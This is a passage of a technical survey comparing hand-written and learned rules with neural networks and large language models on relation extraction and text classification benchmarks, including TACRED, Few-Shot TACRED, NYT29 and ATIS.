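The rules from training sentences also lost much of the precision that makes rules attractive. One likely reason is that the tagger often marks words such as "of" and "the", and a rule built around "of" can match many sentences. The list of rules may also be too long to read. It has one rule for each training sentence that states a relation and has no hand-written rule, so it could have around 10,000 entries before duplicates are removed.

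### TACRED and CoNLL04 in 2026

These network scores are several years old, but scores on TACRED have hardly changed since. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) trained small language models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters on TACRED and other datasets. The best reached an F1 of 71% on TACRED, the same as SpanBERT's published score and slightly below the 73% of LUKE, another encoder from 2020.

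Large general-purpose models did much worse without training on the task. Christou and Tsoumakas gave them a list of the allowed relations but no examples, and GPT-5.4 scored 53% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 45%. They ran GPT-5.4 at its default setting, without extra reasoning, so a longer prompt or more reasoning might have helped. GPT-5.4 still scored well above the hand-written rules, which scored 38%, and it needed neither labelled examples nor rules.

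Errors in TACRED's labels lower every system's score. Other researchers have relabelled the data as Re-TACRED. *Transformer Enhanced Relation Classification* (2025) reports an F1 of 91.5% on this version for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Not all of the rise comes from better labels, because Re-TACRED also drops six of the original relation categories and adds four others. But a network that seems to be wrong about 30% of the time on TACRED is clearly more accurate than that.

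Label errors probably also affect the comparison with rules. A network trained on TACRED can learn the annotators' habits, including their consistent mistakes, while a rule based on the meaning of a relation loses points wherever the annotators mislabelled it. Running the hand-written rules on Re-TACRED would show how much this matters. Corrected labels could not plausibly close a gap of more than 30 points, since most of the gap comes from sentences that no rule matches.

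CoNLL04 is close to saturated. Christou and Tsoumakas's best small model scored 99.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 92.6% without examples. Tang and Surdeanu's network scored 79.5% in 2022, but part of the gap may come from the set-up, because they hid the entities' names from the network. Even so, the 2022 figures understate what a current network can do on this dataset.

### Word counts and transformers on product reviews

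Text classification should be easier for readable models, because single words can be strong clues to a whole text. Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, tested this on Amazon reviews. The task was to infer each review's star rating, from 1 to 5, from its text. They used 10,000 reviews in each of four product categories, with equal numbers of each rating, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

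Their most readable model was VADER, a fixed list of positive and negative words with some rules for combining them. The next most readable was logistic regression on word counts, which learns one weight per word for each rating and adds the weights up. A person can see from the weights that, for example, "refund" counts towards one star, although the model is not a list of rules. They also trained other classifiers, including a small neural network, and used an existing BERT model trained to rate product reviews. Finally, they combined models by giving a classifier BERT's rating along with the words.

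Atrey and colleagues devised a single interpretability score for all these models, on which a higher number means a less readable model. Twenty experts ranked each type of model from 1 to 5 for simplicity, transparency and explainability. The researchers divided each average rank by the highest average for that criterion and weighted the result by 0.2. They divided the number of parameters by the largest number for any model and weighted the result by 0.4. They then added 0.25 for models that represent words as plain counts, 0.50 for counts that favour rarer words (TF-IDF) and 0.75 for word vectors. A combined model's score is the sum of its parts' scores.

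Averaged over the four product categories, some of the results were:

| Model | Interpretability score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VADER | 0.20 | 28.4% |
| Logistic regression, TF-IDF | 0.72 | 50.5% |
| Logistic regression, word vectors | 0.97 | 44.7% |
| BERT | 1.00 | 54.6% |
| Small neural network, TF-IDF | 1.07 | 50.8% |
| Logistic regression, TF-IDF and BERT's rating | 1.72 | 55.4% |
| Small neural network, TF-IDF and BERT's rating | 2.07 | 50.4% |

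Accuracy tends to rise as models become harder to read, but there are large exceptions. With TF-IDF counts as input, a neural network scored barely higher than logistic regression, and replacing the counts with word vectors lowered the score by about 6 points. When both classifiers also received BERT's rating, logistic regression beat the neural network in every category. For office products, a support vector machine on TF-IDF counts came within 0.1 points of BERT.

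The horizontal axis of this trade-off is somewhat questionable, like the one on DARPA's chart. BERT has 183.7 million parameters and the small neural network has 67,845, so the parameter term is 0.4 for BERT and close to zero for every other model. The total score also rates a small network on TF-IDF counts as less readable than BERT, which few people would accept. The accuracies can be compared without the score, and logistic regression is about 4 points less accurate than BERT.

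That figure may be too low. Atrey and colleagues removed punctuation and common words from the reviews, which discards some of the context that BERT can use, and they did not train it further on their own data. The task also limits every model. Most errors were between neighbouring ratings, and whether a mildly pleased customer gives four stars or five is partly chance. Semenova and colleagues argue that this kind of noise lets simple models perform about as well as complex ones.

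VADER's poor result is weaker evidence against rules in general than it seems. Its word list was made for social media and nobody adapted it to product reviews, whereas the logistic regression learned its weights from rated reviews.

### Learning rules from labelled text

Rules can also be learned from labelled examples, for example by training a network and then approximating it with rules. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020) did this with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*. A skipgram is a sequence of words that may leave gaps, so "no infection" can match "no sign of infection".

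Their program estimates how much each word contributes to the network's answer by combining the word's vector with the gradient, which measures how the answer would change if the vector changed slightly. It averages these values over each skipgram, sorts the averages into five levels of importance, and passes these to a standard rule learner. One resulting rule classifies a film review as negative if "too" has high importance and three other items, including "bad" before a full stop, are absent. The rule's answer matched the network's on all 159 training texts it covered.

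On SST-2, a standard set of film review sentences, the 87 rules were right 71% of the time and the network 84.1%. The gap would presumably be larger with a transformer. The rules also can't replace the network, because their conditions refer to importance levels that only the network can supply. They are best understood as explanations of the network, and can be useful for that purpose. For a network used to detect sepsis in hospital discharge notes, 16 rules reproduced its answers with an F1 of 97.9% and showed that it relied heavily on direct mentions of the word "sepsis". When discharge notes were excluded, the evidence was more scattered and it took 196 rules to reach an F1 of 77.3%.

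RuleNN, a system from IBM, produces rules that can be understood without a separate network. In *Learning Explainable Linguistic Expressions with Neural Inductive Logic Programming for Sentence Classification*, Sen, Danilevsky and colleagues (2020) first use a language parser to find the actions in a sentence and who or what takes part in them. Each possible condition is then true (1) or false (0) of each action. In the contract sentence "Notices may be transmitted electronically", for instance, the action is "transmit" and its object is "notices". A rule for the label "communication" could require a verb such as "inform" or "transmit" and an object such as "notice".

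The difficulty is that ordinary training adjusts weights in small steps, while a condition is either in a rule or not. RuleNN gets around this by filling each place in a rule with a weighted mixture of all the conditions:

mixture(*a*) = α₁*P*₁(*a*) + α₂*P*₂(*a*) + …

Here *P*₁(*a*) is 1 if the first condition is true of action *a*, and the weights α are at least zero and add up to 1. To express "and", the system multiplies the mixtures. If each of two mixtures puts a weight of 0.9 on a condition that is true of "transmit", and the other conditions are false, "transmit" gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The sentence gets the highest value that any rule gives to any of its actions. After training, the program extracts the combinations of conditions with non-zero weights that match at least one training sentence. For "communication", this produced 188 rules.

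Sen and colleagues compared RuleNN with a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall and is 1 for a perfect model. On TREC, a set of questions labelled by the type of answer they require, RuleNN averaged 0.83 over six labels and the BiLSTM averaged 0.99. An opaque network given the same conditions as RuleNN averaged 0.73. RuleNN's lower score on TREC therefore seems to come mainly from replacing the words with a fixed set of conditions, and much less from writing the result as rules.

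These areas under the curve probably overstate the readable version's performance a little. Calculating them requires a graded score for each sentence. The weighted mixtures provide one, but an extracted rule only matches or does not match.

### Shallow cues in relation extractors

In all these results, a high benchmark score may not mean that a model has learned the task. Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, found that networks trained on TACRED had partly learned shortcuts instead. In the sentence "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John, a carpenter, and his wife Mary", a network can get Ed's date of birth right just because the sentence mentions a birth and the two marked entities are a person and a date. The same shortcut would wrongly give 1561 as the date of birth of John and Mary.

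This shortcut rarely causes errors on TACRED, because annotators labelled more than one pair of entities in only 17.2% of its sentences. They were also more likely to label the pair that had the relation than another pair of the same types. A network can therefore usually predict the right label without learning whose birth the sentence reports.

To find sentences where the shortcut fails, Rosenman and colleagues ran a SpanBERT classifier over Wikipedia and collected sentences in which it gave the same relation to two or more entity pairs. They labelled 10,844 pairs in 3,000 of these sentences by hand. They then tested four networks trained on TACRED and three trained to answer questions such as "Who founded Facebook?", and converted the answers from those three into relations.

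| Model | F1 on TACRED | Accuracy where the relation holds | Accuracy where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, trained on TACRED | 70.8% | 89.7% | 42.5% |
| BERT, trained on TACRED | 67.5% | 70.0% | 64.8% |
| KnowBERT, trained on TACRED | 71.5% | 84.2% | 62.9% |
| RoBERTa, trained on TACRED | 71.3% | 82.9% | 65.3% |
| SpanBERT, trained on questions | 59.1% | 71.5% | 78.7% |
| BERT, trained on questions | 52.0% | 62.9% | 70.9% |
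| ALBERT, trained on questions | 61.4% | 71.5% | 78.8% |

The question-answering models did worse on TACRED but were better at rejecting false pairs. SpanBERT's 42.5% makes it look weaker than it is, because its suspicious answers determined which sentences went into the test. The other three networks didn't have this disadvantage and still accepted more than a third of the false pairs.

Rosenman and colleagues did not test any rules. The founder rule would avoid this mistake because it checks how both entities are linked to the verb. Hand-written rules can be just as shallow, though. One of the TACRED word patterns assigns a place of birth whenever "was born in" appears between a person and a city, so in "John, whose son Ed was born in York", it would wrongly give York as John's birthplace.

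When Rosenman and colleagues added all the false pairs to the TACRED test set, SpanBERT's precision fell from 70.8% to 43.3% and its F1 fell to 53.8%. If Tang and Surdeanu's hand-written rules made no mistakes on the added pairs, their F1 would remain at 37.8%, and the gap would shrink from 33 points to 16. The rules would still be behind on F1, even on a test with far more misleading pairs than ordinary text, but their precision would be about twice SpanBERT's.

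More data can also repair the fault. The researchers added half of the challenge examples to the training data, enlarging it by about 8%, and tested on the other half. SpanBERT's accuracy on false pairs rose from 41.6% to 83.4%. Its F1 on TACRED rose only from 70.8% to 71.0%, so anyone relying on that benchmark would have seen almost no sign of the improvement.

### Contracts from other companies

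The second dataset in the RuleNN study tests a change of domain, using sentences from legal contracts. The sentences have nine possible labels, such as communication, liability and termination. All 28,174 training sentences come from contracts to which IBM is a party, while the 1,259 test sentences come from the contracts of a wider range of companies.

Sen and colleagues found that RuleNN's rules did about as well as the BiLSTM network, with average areas under the precision-recall curve of 0.78 and 0.77. RuleNN was clearly ahead on four labels, including communication (0.79 against 0.65), and the BiLSTM was well ahead on a label abbreviated "W", possibly warranties (0.81 against 0.69). They attribute the BiLSTM's weaker results to overfitting, because with at least 400,000 parameters it learned features of IBM's contracts that other companies' contracts do not share.

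That is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out other explanations. The paper reports no results on unseen IBM contracts, so the two models might have performed equally well there too. The rules also had more human help on the contracts, where people compiled the lists of related words that the rules' conditions use. For TREC, a program compiled these lists from the training questions. The near tie could therefore come from expert knowledge as much as from a general ability of rules to work in a new domain. The BiLSTM also used fixed word vectors and lacked the broad pretraining of BERT and later models, which would probably have made the network harder to match.

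## Few-shot experiments: classifying relations from one or five examples

The networks in the benchmark comparisons learned from thousands of labelled sentences, but someone who needs to classify a new relation may have only one or two examples. Rules should be at their best here, because a restricted set of models should lose less accuracy when examples are scarce, and a single sentence is enough to write a rule.

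### The Few-Shot TACRED test

In 2021 Sabo and colleagues created Few-Shot TACRED from TACRED to test this situation. It has 10,000 episodes, each a small classification problem with five relations. For each relation, the system gets one support sentence (an example of the relation) in the one-shot version and five in the five-shot version. It then gets three query sentences, each with two marked entities, and must decide which of the five relations, if any, each query expresses.

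The relations in the test are new to the system. As Singh and Blanco explain, the benchmark divides TACRED's 41 relations into 25 for training, 6 for development and 10 for testing. A system may use the training relations, known as background data, to learn how sentences express relations in general. But its only examples of the founder relation, one of the ten test relations, are the support sentences.

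In one episode, a support sentence illustrates the relation between an organisation and its leading members by naming Patrick Graham as president of the local Urban League. One query mentions NAACP President Benjamin Jealous and then Marc Morial, president of the National Urban League. The marked entities are Jealous and the National Urban League, so the right answer is "no relation". A system that only looks for a person, the word "president" and an organisation will get this wrong.

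Most queries express none of the five candidate relations. Singh and Blanco put the share at about 95%, but this figure seems to leave out queries that express one of the other five test relations. Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco (2026) give 97% in *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning*.

Scores on the test are so low mainly because only about 26 of every 1,000 queries state one of the candidate relations. Suppose a system finds 20 of those 26 and wrongly assigns a relation to 49 (5%) of the other 974. It is right on 94.5% of the queries, but its precision is 29% and its F1 is 42%. If half the queries stated a candidate relation, the same error rates would give an F1 of 85%. Some earlier few-shot tests gave every query one of the relations, which Singh and Blanco consider unrealistic.

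### MNAV: comparing sentences with a network

MNAV, the network that Sabo and colleagues built for their test, turns each sentence into a vector. It learns from the background relations to give similar vectors to sentences that state the same relation. To classify a query, it measures how similar the query is to the support sentences for each relation (averaging their vectors if there are five) and chooses the closest relation.

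The hard part is recognising when a sentence states none of the relations. *From Examples to Rules* (Vacareanu, Valenzuela-Escarcega and colleagues, 2022) reports one-shot F1 scores for three methods. The simplest requires a minimum similarity before assigning a relation, and scores only 6.9%. Learning a vector for "none of the above" and treating it as a sixth relation raises the score to 8.4%. MNAV learns several such vectors, presumably because sentences that state none of the relations have little in common, and reaches 12.4%. This is barely better than the 10.8% scored by guessing from the types of the two entities, which ignores the words. With five examples per relation, MNAV scores 30.0%.

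### OdinSynth: searching for a rule

*From Examples to Rules* introduces OdinSynth, a program that searches for a rule that fits a given example. In the sentence "He was a son of David and Mary M Anderson", a user might highlight the part from "He" to "Mary M Anderson". The program can work with the full text between the entities or only with the words on the grammatical path between them, here "He", "son" and "Anderson". The search then goes as follows:

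1. It starts with a placeholder that could become any rule.
2. It replaces the leftmost placeholder with everything the rule language allows there, such as a condition on a word, an optional element or two placeholders in a row.
3. A small version of BERT scores each of the resulting partial rules by how likely it is to lead to a rule that fits.
4. The program continues with the best partial rule found so far, even if that means returning to one it had set aside.
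5. It stops when a rule matches the highlighted text and nothing else, or when it reaches a limit on the number of steps.

For the Anderson sentence, one possible result is `[entity=person] [word=son] [entity=person]`. The program also drops any partial rule that can no longer lead to a match. For example, a partial rule that requires the word "born" can't match this sentence, however it is completed.

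The scoring network makes the search practical. A brute-force search for one of the longer rules that fit the Anderson sentence would have to check more than a billion partial rules. In a test on 1,000 artificial examples, the guided search found a rule for 862 of them within 1,000 steps, typically after about 24. With fixed scores set by hand instead of the network, the search found 283. Another program generated the network's training rules from random text, so training needed no labelled relations.

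A rule can fit its example without capturing the relation. OdinSynth turned a training phrase describing a person as an "indefatigable and enthusiastically received" holder of some job title into a job-title rule that requires the word "indefatigable", so the rule will hardly ever match again. Nothing in the search favours the words that express the relation. OdinSynth's F1 is 15.4% with one example, 3 points above MNAV's, and 24.2% with five, 6 points below MNAV's.

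### Rules built around a single word

Singh and Blanco deal with this weakness by choosing the important word first. Their program looks up a dictionary definition for each word in the support sentence and compares it with a description of the relation, using a network that measures how similar two texts are. The words that are similar enough become anchor words. The program then writes a rule that requires the two entity types and the anchor word in their original order, with any number of other words in between:

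`[entity=person] []* [lemma=president] []* [entity=organization]`

The program wrote this rule from a sentence about John Gay, senior vice president of the National Restaurant Association. It also matches a sentence about Marc Morial in which "the former New Orleans mayor who is" comes between the name and "president". Because the rule allows such extra words, it would also match Benjamin Jealous and the National Urban League in the episode described above.

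Rules of this kind applied to the ordinary word order have an F1 of 16.4% with one example and 32.4% with five. Most of the gain comes from recall, which rises from 10.5% to 30.8% because each additional sentence can add a new anchor word.

Singh and Blanco also trained a language model to write rules. They used CodeT5+, a T5-type model with 220 million parameters that can read and write code. It takes a description of the relation and a sentence with the entity names replaced by their types, and produces one or more rules. They trained it on about 8,000 background sentences with rules generated by either OdinSynth or the anchor-word program.

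The model trained on OdinSynth's rules scored 20.1% with one example, compared with 15.4% for OdinSynth itself. It found many more of the relations, perhaps because its input included the relation's description, which OdinSynth does not use. The model trained on anchor-word rules scored 14.4%, well below the 20.2% that the original rules scored when they covered both word order and grammatical paths. Singh and Blanco suspect that 8,000 sentences are too few for the model to learn which words resemble a description.

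The best results came from pooling the anchor-word rules with the model's rules and choosing the relation with the most matches, which raised the one-shot F1 to 23.7%. The neural networks help generate these rules, but they are used in matching only through the entity tagger and the parser.

### Soft matching: the same rules, matched by a network

Vacareanu and colleagues put less effort into writing the rules and more into matching them. Their program uses as its rule either the shortest grammatical path between the two entities in the support sentence or the words between them. With exact matching, such rules find only 3% of the relations in the one-shot test, so the researchers trained a network to score how close a sentence is in meaning to a rule.

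The training data cost no human labelling, thanks to a simple observation. A program can turn any sentence with two entities into a rule, and that rule then belongs to that sentence, whatever the relation between the entities may be. From "John moved to New York City" it gets

`[ne=per]+ <nsubj moved >nmod_to [ne=loc]+`

without needing a name for the relation. Vacareanu and colleagues collected about 140 million such pairs from a large collection of web text, then removed duplicates and thinned out the most common rules and entity types, which left about 4 million. They had GPT-3.5 reword sentences ("John relocated to New York City") and paired each rewording with the original rule, which added 1.6 million pairs. They also replaced some entity types with synonyms, such as "human" for "person".

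The training is contrastive, which means that the network learns to tell matching pairs from others. It takes 512 pairs at a time and computes the cosine similarity *s*ᵢⱼ between every rule *i* and every sentence *j*. In the usual form of this method, the loss for rule *i* is

loss = −log( exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ) ),

where τ is a constant that training adjusts. The loss is close to zero when the rule is much closer to its own sentence than to the other 511. One drawback is that a batch may contain two sentences about founders, in which case the training pushes each one away from the other's rule, although both rules fit.

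At prediction time, the system first tries to match the rules exactly. If no rule matches, the network compares the query with each rule, and a similarity above a threshold counts as a match. Vacareanu and colleagues chose the threshold on the development relations. (An earlier system, NERO, used soft matching only to label training data for an ordinary network.)

With one example, the exact stage contributes little to the score on Few-Shot TACRED. The two-stage system has an F1 of 24.5%, while soft matching alone has 24.8%. Exact rules find 2.9% of the relations and the two-stage system finds 19.7%, so only about one in seven right answers comes from an exact match. With five examples, the share is almost two in five. When an answer comes from soft matching, a person can see which rule was closest and what score it got, but not why the network gave that score.

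The researchers also measured what each part of the training data contributes by leaving it out:

| Training data (two-stage system, development relations) | One-shot F1 | Five-shot F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 40.5% | 52.5% |
| Without entity-type synonyms | 39.3% | 49.9% |
| Without rewordings | 32.7% | 46.0% |
| Without removing duplicates and thinning common rules | 29.2% | 46.2% |

The rewordings add nearly 8 points in the one-shot version, so a good part of the network's ability to recognise new wordings comes from GPT-3.5. Thinning out common rules adds even more, perhaps partly because similar sentences in a batch then clash less often.

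All these scores are far above the 24.5% on the test relations. The researchers chose the threshold on the development relations, so it suits them. There are also only six development relations, and some relations are easier than others. A difference of a few points between two systems on ten relations may not hold for another ten.

### Rules against the network on Few-Shot TACRED

| Method | One-shot F1 | Five-shot F1 |
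|---|---|---|
| MNAV (network) | 12.4% | 30.0% |
| OdinSynth | 15.4% | 24.2% |
| Shortest-path rules, exact matching | 5.6% | 17.5% |
| Shortest-path rules, soft matching | 24.8% | 34.6% |
| Anchor-word rules on word order | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Anchor-word and model-written rules | 23.7% | 32.6% |
| The same, with reworded queries | 24.2% | 35.8% |

With one example, the best rules score about twice as much as MNAV. With five, their lead over MNAV shrinks to a few points, and their lead over CKPT is smaller still. CKPT, a later network, scored 15.1% with one example and 32.3% with five. Theory predicts roughly this narrowing between a more restricted model and a network as the number of examples grows.

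The systems used different information, so this is not a clean comparison of rules with networks. MNAV learned from the 25 background relations, the soft matcher learned from 5.6 million artificial pairs, and the anchor-word program used descriptions of the relations. A network that compared sentences directly after training on millions of artificial pairs might also have beaten MNAV.

Exact matching performs very poorly with shortest-path rules, but better-written exact rules come within about one point of soft matching in the one-shot test, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. Soft matching has a precision of 33.5% and a recall of 19.7%, whereas the pooled exact rules have a precision of 20.3% and a recall of 28.6%. These exact rules have higher recall than precision, the reverse of the usual pattern for hand-written rules, because many of them allow any words between the anchor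 and the entities. An analyst who has to check every answer would prefer the soft matcher for its higher precision, even though its matches are harder to explain.

The figures in the last row depend on a language model at prediction time. GPT-3.5 rewords each query five times, and the system then tries the exact rules on the rewordings. A person can still see which rule matched, but it may have matched a rewording rather than the original sentence. If a rewording changes who founded what, a good rule will give a wrong answer. This is still easier to check than a similarity score, since the person can compare the two sentences. But rewording brings back an opaque step for a gain of only 0.5 points with one example and 3.2 points with five.

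### Where the exact rules fail

Singh and Blanco examined 50 errors of their best system in the one-shot test and 50 in the five-shot test.

| Cause of the error | One-shot | Five-shot |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is too general | 30% | 20% |
| A rule comes close but does not match | 26% | 20% |
| No rule comes close | 14% | 26% |
| The anchor word is wrong | 4% | 12% |

Another 6% to 8% were errors in TACRED's own labels, and the rest had less common causes.

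The near misses show a familiar problem with exact rules. A rule based on "founder" missed a sentence about three people who "founded" the company Pluribus. A soft matcher would probably have caught it, and so would the rule if a person had added "founded". Other misses are harder to prevent. No rule came close to matching a sentence that calls a man named Graham "a Southern Tutchone Indian", which states his origin in words that a handful of examples is unlikely to contain.

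No sensible person, however, would have written the overly general rules. One rule assigned the founder relation to any person and organisation with a noun between them on the grammatical path, so the system labelled a chief operating officer as the founder of Tribeca Enterprises. Another had the anchor word "say", and the system labelled a foreign ministry as a school that someone had attended. These errors reflect a weakness in the programs that wrote the rules more than in rules as such. People can also find and fix the mistakes easily by reading the rules, and in editing trials in both papers, experts considerably improved the results for single relations.

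### NYT29: the network wins with one example

The same researchers also used a few-shot version of NYT29, a dataset of *New York Times* sentences. MNAV did best of these systems in its one-shot test.

| Method | One-shot F1 | Five-shot F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MNAV (network) | 29.0% | 21.1% |
| Entity types only | 18.0% | 18.2% |
| Exact matching, then soft matching | 16.8% | 22.8% |
| Best exact rules, with reworded sentences | 22.3% | 26.9% |

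With one example, soft matching does worse than guessing from the entity types. The best exact rules score 22.3% when GPT-3.5 rewords both the support sentences and the queries, but 13.6% without any rewording.

The choice of relations probably explains a good part of this. The test has only five relations, so every episode contains all of them. *The Answer Lies Within* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists three that link one place to another: a neighbourhood to its city, a country to its regions, and a region to its country. Writers often express these relations with just a comma, as in "SoHo, Manhattan" and "Athens, Greece". Such phrases have no anchor word, and all three relations have the same entity types. Anchor-word rules on word order therefore have an F1 of just 2%.

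Vacareanu and colleagues describe a soft rule that requires two places, one in apposition to the other. It barely distinguishes "SoHo, Manhattan", which scores 0.68, from "Athens, Greece", which scores 0.69. To fix this, the researchers add the names from the support sentence to the rule when both entities have the same type. A rule with Wynwood (a neighbourhood) and Miami then gives SoHo 0.29 and Athens 0.21, while a rule with Berlin and Germany gives them 0.24 and 0.37. The ranking is now right, but only because the network encodes what sort of places these are, which nobody can read from the rule.

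MNAV also had much more background data for NYT29, with 56,620 labelled examples of relations compared with 8,163 for TACRED. These examples may have taught it the quirks of the labels. NYT29 was labelled automatically by searching sentences for pairs of entities from a database of known facts, so a sentence about a man's lecture in Paris can be labelled as stating his place of death if he died there. A network can learn these quirks, whereas a rule based on the wording will score lower for ignoring them.

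MNAV does worse with five examples than with one, mostly because its recall falls from 34% to 15%. One possible reason is that it averages the vectors of the support sentences, and the average of five varied or mislabelled sentences does not resemble any real one. The rules' five-shot lead on NYT29 is due as much to MNAV's decline as to their own improvement.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

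MNAV and CKPT date from 2021 and 2022. Large language models can do the same task from a prompt, and they now outperform the rules on Few-Shot TACRED.

Guo and colleagues tested two models with about 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They showed each model a support sentence and a query and asked whether the two express a similar relation, without giving the relation's name. When asked directly, the models had F1 scores of 9.0% and 4.1%. Asking them to reason first raised the scores only to about 10%. In one typical error, a model matched a sentence about a man "also known as" something else with one about a company that "was known as" Karstadt. TACRED has separate relations for people's names and companies' names, so a rule that checks entity types would avoid this error.

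The models did much better with a more structured prompt called CogRE. It has the model summarise how the two entities are related in each sentence, focus on the phrases that express the relation, and then compare the summaries. With this prompt alone, Phi-4 scored 31.1% and Qwen2.5 scored 28.8%.

Guo and colleagues then trained the models on 20,000 sentence pairs from the background relations by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs. A correct "yes" earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3, while a correct "no" earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1. A correct answer earned an extra reward if its explanation contained phrases typical of the relation, such as "enroll" and "attend" for schools. A program had collected these phrases from the untrained model's correct answers. After this training, Phi-4 reached 37.3%.

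These scores are imprecise because Guo and colleagues used a sample of 1,000 episodes, in which only 82 queries express one of the candidate relations. Phi-4's recall of 61% therefore has a standard error of about 5 points. Their soft-matching figures are identical to those in the 2024 paper, so they probably come from the full test rather than this sample.

Chakma and colleagues reached the same conclusion using the full test. They asked newer models from the Qwen3 family about one relation at a time and gave the models the relation's name, a description and the support sentence.

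| System, one-shot Few-Shot TACRED | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft matching | 33.5% | 19.7% | 24.8% |
| Anchor-word and model-written exact rules | 20.3% | 28.6% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 28.7% | 17.8% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 31.6% | 40.3% | 35.4% |
| The same, with four additional examples found automatically | 39.4% | 39.4% | 39.4% |

The smaller Qwen3 performs slightly worse than the rules. The larger one finds twice as many relations as soft matching at nearly the same precision, and it does about as well with one example as the best rules do with five.

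Some of the additional examples in the last row were new sentences written by the language model, and the rest came from a search through 2.3 million web sentences. For the search, Chakma and colleagues used the soft matcher to find sentences whose grammatical paths resemble that of the support sentence. They argue that the rules help the language model by finding these examples. The results for the 4-billion model give some support for this, since the best mixture with rule-based search scored 27.6%, compared with 26.0% when an ordinary sentence-similarity search supplied the examples. For the 14-billion model, the scores were 39.4% and 39.3%, so the rules made no real difference.

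Another part of their system works more like a rule. Before asking about a relation, they checked whether the two entities had the right types for it, just as the founder rule requires a person and an organisation. The check ruled out 86% of the candidate relations, which saved computing time and raised precision with little loss of recall. However, the language model itself carried out the check, so the step was not transparent.

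On NYT29, the language models beat MNAV only after training. Guo and colleagues compare CogRE with soft matching, which scored 16.8%, and with other prompts, but not with MNAV, which scored 29.0%. With the CogRE prompt alone, Phi-4 scored 17.3% and Qwen2.5 scored 24.7%. After training on the background relations, they reached 45.0% and 48.1%. The trained Phi-4 also scored 31.8% on a third dataset, based on Wikidata, which it had not trained on, while soft matching scored 6.3%. That sample contained only 51 queries with a relation on offer, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

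Some of the success on NYT29 may come from memory. Chakma and colleagues left the dataset out because it mostly concerns well-known people and places. They found that language models could often give the right relation from the two names alone, without seeing the sentence. Such recall would not help anyone extract facts about obscure companies or new events.

Models of this size are small by the standards of late 2026, so 39.4% is unlikely to be the limit. Christou and Tsoumakas obtained an F1 of 53% with GPT-5.4 on ordinary TACRED without any examples, which also suggests that higher scores are possible, although a much larger share of the sentences in that test have a relation. However, Guo and colleagues report that two large models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, also performed poorly with the two simple prompts.

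The models that rules are compared with have improved much more than the rules have. The programs that wrote the rules in these experiments relied on a small BERT, a sentence-similarity network and a model with 220 million parameters, and many of their errors came from rules that a competent reader would have rejected. The results therefore show that a good language model classifies better than rules written by weaker models. The gap might be smaller if an equally strong model had written the rules.

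CogRE offers some transparency because it explains every answer in words. Two people with a background in language processing scored samples of these explanations on whether they gave correct, concise summaries and matched the definitions in TACRED or NYT29. Training with the phrase reward raised Phi-4's total score on TACRED from 89 to 111 out of 120. But these ratings measure only whether an explanation is plausible, and the training directly rewards the use of expected phrases.

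The steps that Phi-4 writes affect its answers overall. Its F1 on TACRED fell from 31.1% to 12.6% without the summaries and to 9.8% without the reasoning. These results do not show that any particular explanation is faithful.

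## Experiments that vary the amount of labelled data, and low-resource languages

Rules beat the MNAV network on Few-Shot TACRED with one example per relation, but they were far behind a network trained on the full dataset. At some amount of data in between, a network must overtake the rules. To find out where, researchers train the same network on several amounts of data and plot a learning curve of its score against the number of labelled examples. A finished set of rules is a horizontal line on the plot, and the crossover point is where the curve meets that line.

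The horizontal line makes the rules look slightly better than they are, because people usually look at labelled examples while they write rules, and someone has to label those examples too.

### Regular expressions for flight queries

*Marrying Up Regular Expressions with Neural Networks* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2018) used ATIS, a set of queries to an airline information service. One task was to classify each query by its intent, such as asking about flights or about airlines. The rules were regular expressions (regexes), a standard notation for text patterns. One regex labels a query "airline" if it contains "list" or "list the" followed by a name from a list of airlines. A paid annotator wrote the 54 intent regexes in about an hour and a half, working from 20 examples of each intent.

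Luo and colleagues used a BiLSTM and tried several ways of adding the regexes to it. For intents, the best way was to guide the network's attention by rewarding it during training for giving more weight to the words in a matching regex, such as "flights from".

| Examples per intent | Network: accuracy | Network: macro-F1 | Network with regexes: accuracy | Network with regexes: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
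| 5 | 60.0% | 45.3% | 75.4% | 54.9% |
| 10 | 64.6% | 60.6% | 85.4% | 71.2% |
| 20 | 80.5% | 63.6% | 88.8% | 75.6% |
| All 4,978 queries | 98.8% | 92.5% | 99.0% | 96.2% |

The regexes alone had an accuracy of 69.0% and a macro-F1 of 70.3%. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the separate intents, so a rare intent counts as much as a common one. The plain network overtook the regexes in accuracy between 10 and 20 examples per intent, but its macro-F1 was still lower at 20. The regexes were better at the rare intents, which have little effect on accuracy because about seven in ten test queries ask about flights. A program that always answered "flight" would have an accuracy of about 71% but a macro-F1 of only about 5%.

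The annotator had seen 20 examples of each intent, so the comparisons at 5 and 10 examples favour the regexes.

In the other task, filling slots such as the departure city, the network outperformed the regexes even with only about five examples of each slot. Its F1 across all slots was 83.9%, compared with 70.8% for the 115 regexes, which took 5.5 hours to write. Giving the network the output of a different, simpler set of regexes as an additional input raised its five-example score to 89.0%. With all the training data, the gain shrank to 0.1 points.

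### Compiling a regex into a network

In these experiments the regexes only advise a network that still has to learn from examples. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Cold-Start and Interpretability*, instead convert the regexes into a network that gives almost the same answers before any training. One of their regexes finds queries about distance:

`$* (how (far | long) | distance) $*`

`$*` stands for any number of words and `|` means "or", so the regex matches any query that contains "how far", "how long" or "distance".

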